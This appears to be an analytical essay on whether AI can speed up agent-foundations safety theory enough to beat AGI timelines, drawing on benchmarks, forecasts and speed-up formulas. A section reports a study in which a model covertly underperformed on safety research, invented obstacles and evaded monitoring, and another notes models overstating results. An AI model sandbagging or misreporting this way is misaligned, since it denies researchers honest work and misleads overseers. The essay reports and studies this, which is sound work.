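Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it could match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

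This saving matters for Soares's argument because a run could do only one experiment at a time. Opus 5.5 reached the same point with less sequential computing, which more people working in parallel could not have achieved. But the tasks are small and runs lasted days at most, so the result shows that AI can shorten some serial work, but not that it can shorten serial work that takes 25 years.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months. So the speed at which AI reaches the expert's level is improving much faster than its ability to exceed that level.

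Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the AIs' final submissions by originality. Some only adjusted a known recipe, some combined known parts, and some substantially changed a part. None contained a part that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and only 8% of them substantially changed a known part. So the result doesn't show that people are more inventive than AI on these tasks. Perhaps nobody needs to invent anything when they have forty hours, one processor and a known target.

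The AIs also had the advantage of a reliable score to work towards, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the multiplier of the slightly older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts always had a score, so they might also have done worse without one. Without the score, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 usually built them from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test.

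Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, the other leading Anthropic model in the study, rarely repeated an experiment.

### Inventing a method

Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as a method human researchers had recently found, which the models had never seen.

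OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both fell far short of the human method's gain, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent such a method.

This comparison covers only one problem, and the human method was picked afterwards because it had succeeded. Most human researchers trying to improve training in the same period would not have found it either. A fairer comparison would give the same problem to a group of people who didn't know the answer. Even so, this one is a useful contrast with TasteVal, where models could do very well by combining existing methods.

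### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

A theorist has to choose between research directions long before anyone can judge the results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI can make this choice in safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, then asked experienced researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. An AI passes on a pair if it picks the preferred proposal, so guessing would give 50%.

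The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With only 92 pairs, a model with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 70% could easily score 60%, so the test is weak evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing.

Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 and found scores near chance, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring below chance. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available on most other tests, so the advances that improved models at mathematics and programming have not made them agree more with safety researchers.

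The test measures agreement with the researchers, however, so an AI with better judgement than theirs would disagree with them and score low. The proposals were also for experiments, which are probably easier to judge than a proposed definition of agency. The researchers kept only pairs on which they felt confident, so the test leaves out the close decisions that people find hardest.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared the proposals with what people in those fields published in 2026, instead of asking anyone's opinion of them. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but were far behind in the specific approaches they suggested. The test measures how well a model anticipates a field, not how well it could lead one, because a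 brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a failure.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a test from political economy, comes closer to separating skill at choosing questions from skill at designing studies. It compared AI's proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. TasteVal found the same strength in design but didn't test the choice of question, because the researchers set the problem in every task.

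These tests measure different things and none is very precise, but AI does worse on all three when it has to decide what is worth studying. That decision is a large part of the work in agent foundations.

### What theorists report

Nobody seems to have built a benchmark for agent foundations, so the direct evidence comes from people's accounts of their own experience. In one from 2026, a theorist who works with David Lorell writes that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model at least once a day on average when the two work together.

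The models have been most useful as a better search engine, finding known facts that bear on the problem. They can sometimes combine several such facts to complete a long, technical proof that needs no new idea. They often write useful code, and in the months before the account was written they had begun to speed up the pair's programming a great deal. But for anything new they have almost always been useless, producing sentences that used the right vocabulary but made no sense.

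Most of this experience was with models older than Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. When asked whether those two were any different at new theory, one person reported no significant change but admitted to having become lazy about testing for it. Another, apparently Lorell, was still testing both. He thought they were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but was undecided about the rest.

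This is the experience of one small team working on its own problems, without a controlled test. It is also hard to compare with the results in mathematics. OpenAI's October results came from a stronger model that Lorell could not have used, and each took about three hours of computing. Even that model produced nothing publishable on nine out of ten problems, so someone who tried it casually would also have seen mostly failures.

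The more important difference is that each of OpenAI's 372 problems came with a statement that specialists agreed on, so the model could check whether it had finished. Lorell and his colleague more often need to work out what the statement should be. A stronger model might well finish more of their proofs without helping them much to find the right statement.

### Whether the AI does its best

A model's record at capabilities research may also overstate how much it will help with safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

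To measure this, OpenAI used matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed a smaller share of the graded items when the task was presented as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

The drop was associated with the model having ethical doubts. Some of the tasks, such as teaching another model to evade monitoring, could well raise such doubts, and OpenAI says that refusing openly would arguably have been right in many cases. But GPT-6 Astra didn't refuse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

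The tasks involved coding, so the size of the gap may be different for theory. The harm to a theorist would depend on the task. If a model holds back on a proof, the theorem stays unproved, and the theorist can try another model. If it gives a false proof, Lean will reject it, whether or not the error was deliberate. But if a model is asked to define corrigibility and gives a poor definition, a theorist can't easily tell whether it couldn't do better or chose not to. A comparison like OpenAI's could reveal the difference, but only if somebody can grade the definitions.

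### Where AI has saved time

Theorists usually propose a definition, work out what follows from it, find a consequence that looks wrong, change the definition and repeat. AI can now do much of the work between proposing a definition and changing it, because finding known results, proving consequences and checking proofs are mostly well-defined tasks. A theorist who would once have spent three months discovering that a definition implies something absurd might now find out in a day.

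People still supply most of the definitions and most of the judgements that a consequence is absurd. How much AI speeds up the whole loop therefore depends on how theorists divided their time before AI. If they spent most of that time on proofs, AI has already removed most of the wait, but it has removed little if they spent most of their time working out what to define, as Altair's years without a theory suggest. Nobody has published measurements of how agent foundations researchers divide their time.

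There is also no direct measure of how well AI can propose definitions that people will later find useful. Researchers could adapt Epoch AI's method to test this by describing the informal worry behind a new piece of theory to a model that has not been exposed to the theory, and asking it for a formal account. Logical induction would have been a good case, but it has been public since 2016, and current models have almost certainly been trained on text about it. The test needs a finished but unpublished result, and agent foundations produces few of those each year.

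## How many years are left, and how large a speed-up would be needed

AI has shortened the wait for proofs far more than the wait for definitions. Several well-known forecasters sharply shortened their AI timelines during 2026, so theory may have less time to finish.

### Forecasts from late 2026

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years. His earlier estimate was three to five years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

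On 25 November Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. His provisional estimate was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a lower bar than Hassabis sets.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones more exactly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

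The group's views changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) looked at an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, then thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was as likely as not to arrive before 2029.

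The biggest reason for the change in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models and estimated that the pace had about doubled. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

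This relies heavily on one assessment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, which mostly put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

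However, people who expected slower progress have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting world events, had expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054.

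The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic in their forecasts. Todd found that what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. The same correction would stretch Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to between two and nine years. This is only a rough guide, because the correction comes from much shorter forecasts.

### The case for two more decades

In 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made a detailed case for longer timelines. His median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all the work people can do remotely, and he gave about a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

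Erdil estimated that the world pays roughly $20 trillion a year for remote work, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure. If growth continued without slowing, it would take seven to eight years. But growth that fast rarely lasts. Internet companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. Erdil expected the growth rate in AI to fall by around 30% with every doubling of revenue, in which case reaching $20 trillion would take decades.

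He also doubted that AI could accelerate its own development much by writing better software, because in addition to ideas, researchers need computing power and data to run experiments. He expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy.

His third reason was the computing power needed to run the AI workers. He assumed that they would at first need at least as much as the brains of the people they replaced. He estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million human brains. He expected it to be about 20 years before the world could afford enough chips to exceed all human brains combined.

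If Erdil is right, theory has much more time. The 25 years of serial work in Soares's model, counted from MIRI's 2014 agenda, would end about six years before AI could do all remote work.

Events since then have mostly weakened Erdil's case. He put the AI industry's total revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, but Todd reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. METR's finding more directly undermines his second reason, because AI seems to have sped up AI research before it had any large effect on employment or GDP. His third reason has held up better, but it concerns the last stage of automation. AI could transform science, and much else, before there are enough chips to do everybody's job.

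| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best people | probably in 2027 |
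| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | median about 2045 |

None of these milestones is itself transformative AI. AI that can do all white-collar work might take years to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so a theorist may have somewhat longer than the time left until these dates.

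### The chance that theory pays off first

Nobody knows the timeline or the lag, so it makes sense to spread probability over a range of values for each. Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI is 2 years away, a 30% chance that it is 5 years away, a 20% chance of 12 years and a 20% chance of 25 years. These illustrative numbers give most weight to short timelines but leave some room for Erdil's longer timelines.

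The table does the same for theory. Three years stands for a modest payoff, such as a definition that people use in safety tests. Eight years is how long Einstein took to develop general relativity. Twenty-three and 47 years are what would remain of 35-year and 59-year lags that started in 2014. The last row is for theories that never pay off, which averages of past lags leave out.

| Years until theory pays off | Chance of this | Chance that AI takes longer | Product |
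|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 8 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 23 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 47 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| never | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Adding up the last column gives a 21% chance that theory pays off first. More than half of this comes from the longest timeline. If AI takes 25 years, theory has a 60% chance of being ready, which contributes 12 of the 21 points (0.2 × 60%). This quantifies Manheim's bet on longer timelines and shows that much of the value of slow theory comes from futures that most of these forecasters consider unlikely.

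The chance falls to 8% if every timeline is half as long and rises to 40% if every timeline is twice as long. Halving the time that theory needs also gives 40%, because only the ratio of that time to the timeline matters. Adding ten years to every timeline gives 36%.

The choice of payoff has a larger effect than any of these. Suppose a theorist works only on problems that take three years when they succeed, and a fifth of them fail. The chance of a payoff in time is then 0.8 × 70% = 56%.

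This calculation treats the timeline and the lag as unrelated. They are not, if the AI that makes timelines short can also do theory.

### The speed-up that theory would need

Let L now stand for the years of serial work that remain at human speed. People work alone for h years, after which AI makes the work go s times as fast. The theory is ready by year T if:

h + (L − h)/s ≤ T

Solving for s gives the smallest speed-up that is enough:

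s = (L − h) ÷ (T − h)

Suppose a serial project starts today and would take people 25 years without AI (L = 25), AI starts helping after 2 years, and the deadline is in 5 years. People finish 2 years' worth of the work before AI starts helping. The remaining 23 years' worth must be done in 3 years, so the speed-up s must be 23 ÷ 3, or about 7.7.

| Serial work left at human speed | T = 3 years | T = 5 years | T = 10 years |
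|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years (Soares's figure, starting now) | 23 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 23 years (the rest of a 35-year lag from 2014) | 21 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 47 years (the rest of a 59-year lag from 2014) | 45 | 15 | 5.6 |

The speed-up needed depends much more on the timeline than on the choice of lag from Bellman's history. Using the 59-year lag instead of the 35-year lag roughly doubles the required speed-up. Shortening the deadline from five years to three triples it, because theorists then have AI's help for one year instead of three.

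For the same reason, the speed-up needed depends heavily on when AI starts helping. With 25 years of work and a five-year deadline, s has to be 5 if AI starts helping today, but 21 if it starts after four years. In the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, AI researchers better than any human arrive in mid-2027, and AI can do all white-collar work by the end of that year. The remaining 24.5 years of theory would then have to fit into six months, which requires a speed-up of 49.

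The rows for the 35-year and 59-year lags also favor theory, because they count every year since 2014 as a year of steady progress.

### Work that AI can't speed up

So far the formula has assumed that AI speeds up everything. But people may still need to understand the theory, check that it means what they wanted, and persuade AI developers to use it. Let c be the share of the remaining work that stays at human speed:

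h + c(L − h) + (1 − c)(L − h)/s ≤ T

In the example, 23 years of work are left when AI starts helping. If a fifth of that work still has to be done at human speed, that part alone takes 4.6 years. Only three years are available, so the theory would be late however much AI speeds up the rest. Even with infinitely fast AI, it would be ready 6.6 years from now.

Smaller shares of human-speed work also raise the required speed-up considerably. If 5% of the work stays at human speed, AI has to do the rest about 12 times as fast, compared with 7.7 times if it could speed up all of the work. At 10% the figure is 30, and at 12% it is 84. Above 13% (3 ÷ 23), no AI speed-up would be enough to meet the deadline. In computer science this effect is known as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it benefits from more processors.

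The 13% is easy to use up. The Qwen Team cited the theorem about world models within about a year, which is quick by historical standards but is a third of the time available. Checking whether a definition of corrigibility captures the right concern could easily take as long.

The share isn't fixed, though. People can study the early parts of a theory while AI works on the later ones, so some of the human work need not add to the total time. They can also save time by understanding less and trusting the AI more, but that would make the unnoticed mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues more likely.

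### How fast researchers are getting

A speed-up of 7.7 may already exist in some kinds of research, although estimates differ widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so he used a standard economic formula:

speed-up = (increase in code) ^ (share of time spent coding)

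If researchers used to spend half their time coding, this gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer or less useful code than people do. He assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so the true figure could be higher.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding to a labour speed-up of about ten times. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. For overall progress to double in speed through better methods alone, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

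Cotra's estimate is for November and Kwa's for the spring, so part of the difference may be real growth. But her figure depends on the whole doubling being due to AI, and on METR's central estimate being right. Kwa uses a different rule, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of AI research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (amount of computing)^0.45

By this rule a doubling takes a labour speed-up of only 3.5, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 takes less than 2.

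Both estimates are for people who build AI. Kwa's first formula can be adapted to theorists by replacing code with proofs. If proofs used to take half of a theorist's time, AI would have to multiply the number of proofs by nearly sixty to make the research 7.7 times as fast. If proofs used to take a fifth of the time, AI would have to multiply their number by more than 26,000.

Even this may be too hopeful, because the formula assumes that extra proofs can partly make up for a shortage of definitions. If they can't, someone who spends half their time on definitions can at most double their speed, however fast the proofs come. Kwa shows that coding and the rest of research at Anthropic can substitute for each other to some extent, but nobody has comparable evidence for theory. The amount of code at Anthropic rose eightfold, and without any substitution it could at most have doubled.

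### Running many researchers at once

AI companies could also run enormous numbers of AI theorists. In a July 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) explains why this might help less than people expect. His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

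In the usual economic models, research can go arbitrarily fast if it has enough researchers. Trammell adds a second input he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, avoid repeating each other and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example. In his model, whichever input is scarcer limits progress.

Progress after AI takes over AI research then depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it is slower still, AI research may settle at a higher but steady rate of growth. Trammell doesn't know which case holds, and says that researchers have barely studied the question.

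He describes two obstacles that affect theory differently. One is the serial depth of experiments. More chips allow more training runs at once but don't make any single run shorter. Agent foundations mostly avoids this obstacle because it needs few large experiments. A long argument has serial depth too, but nobody has to wait weeks between steps for a model to train.

The other obstacle is coordination, which applies fully to theory. A million AI theorists are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. AIs may coordinate better than the human researchers whose efforts, in Soares's experience, didn't add together. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement, because new copies can start with everything the earlier ones know and share their notes without years of training.

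AI copies that think alike miss the same things. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though he thinks developers will eventually be able to make them more varied. In agent foundations, where researchers still disagree about the basic concepts, too little variety among researchers could be a bigger problem than having too few of them.

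Adding more copies of an AI also doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Standard models ignore this difference, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In the paper's own model, doing the automated tasks more efficiently helps less and less, because the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. For example, if AI can prove theorems but can't choose definitions, more copies will just prove more theorems about the wrong definitions.

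The speed-up s can therefore be much smaller than the number of AI researchers. A thousand of them might make theory two or three times as fast, or hardly any faster. Whatever their number, AI researchers can raise s further by thinking faster than people or having better judgement about what to try. Trammell proposes measuring the effect of numbers by giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of agents and seeing when adding more stops helping. For agent foundations, such a test would need to cover writing definitions as well as proofs.

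### The deadline moves too

The same AI that speeds up theory also speeds up AI research, which brings transformative AI closer. The published forecasts already allow for some of this, so it would be a mistake to shorten them again. Suppose instead that transformative AI is D years away at today's pace. After h years, AI makes theory s times as fast and AI research a times as fast. Theory then finishes first if:

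(L − h)/s ≤ (D − h)/a

or, put another way:

s/a ≥ (L − h) ÷ (D − h)

With L = 25, h = 2 and D = 5, the right-hand side is again 7.7, but now theory has to speed up 7.7 times as much as AI research does. Speeding both up equally never changes which comes first. If both go ten times as fast, theory needs another 2.3 years, while transformative AI arrives in less than four months.

Theory has one advantage over AI research: it needs few experiments. By the rule that Kwa uses, making researchers 3.5 times as fast only doubles the pace of AI research, because they also have to run experiments. The same help could make theorists' work up to 3.5 times as fast. This gap widens slowly as AI gets better. For theory to finish first in the example, AI would have to make researchers about 92 times as fast. AI research would then go 12 times as fast and deliver transformative AI within three months, just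 enough time for the theorists to do 23 years of work.

That calculation keeps the amount of computing fixed, which favours theory. Kwa says computing is currently tripling every year. He considers a case in which it grows eightfold over two years and researchers become 3.5 times as fast, which makes AI research 5.1 times as fast. Theorists with the same help would fall behind AI research. They could use some of the new chips to run more AI theorists, but only as many as can usefully work together.

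All of this also assumes that AI helps theorists as much as it helps the people who build AI. So far it has probably helped theorists less, because building AI involves far more tasks with a score to improve. If that continues, s/a stays below 1, and AI's help makes theory later relative to its deadline, even though the theory arrives sooner.

People could deliberately change the ratio by slowing AI research while using AI for theory. Suppose governments halt AI progress two years from now, with 23 years of serial work left. The theory would take another 9 years at Kwa's speed-up of 2.5, and just over 2 at Cotra's figure of 10. If a fifth of the work has to stay at human speed, it would take 12 years and 6.4 years respectively. Both are much shorter than the 23 years people would need alone, so a halt and automated theory work better together than separately.

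Lifland and colleagues want a halt before companies build a Superhuman AI Researcher, because they don't think the companies are on track to align it. Theorists would then have only weaker AI to help them, so their work would speed up less and the halt would have to last longer.
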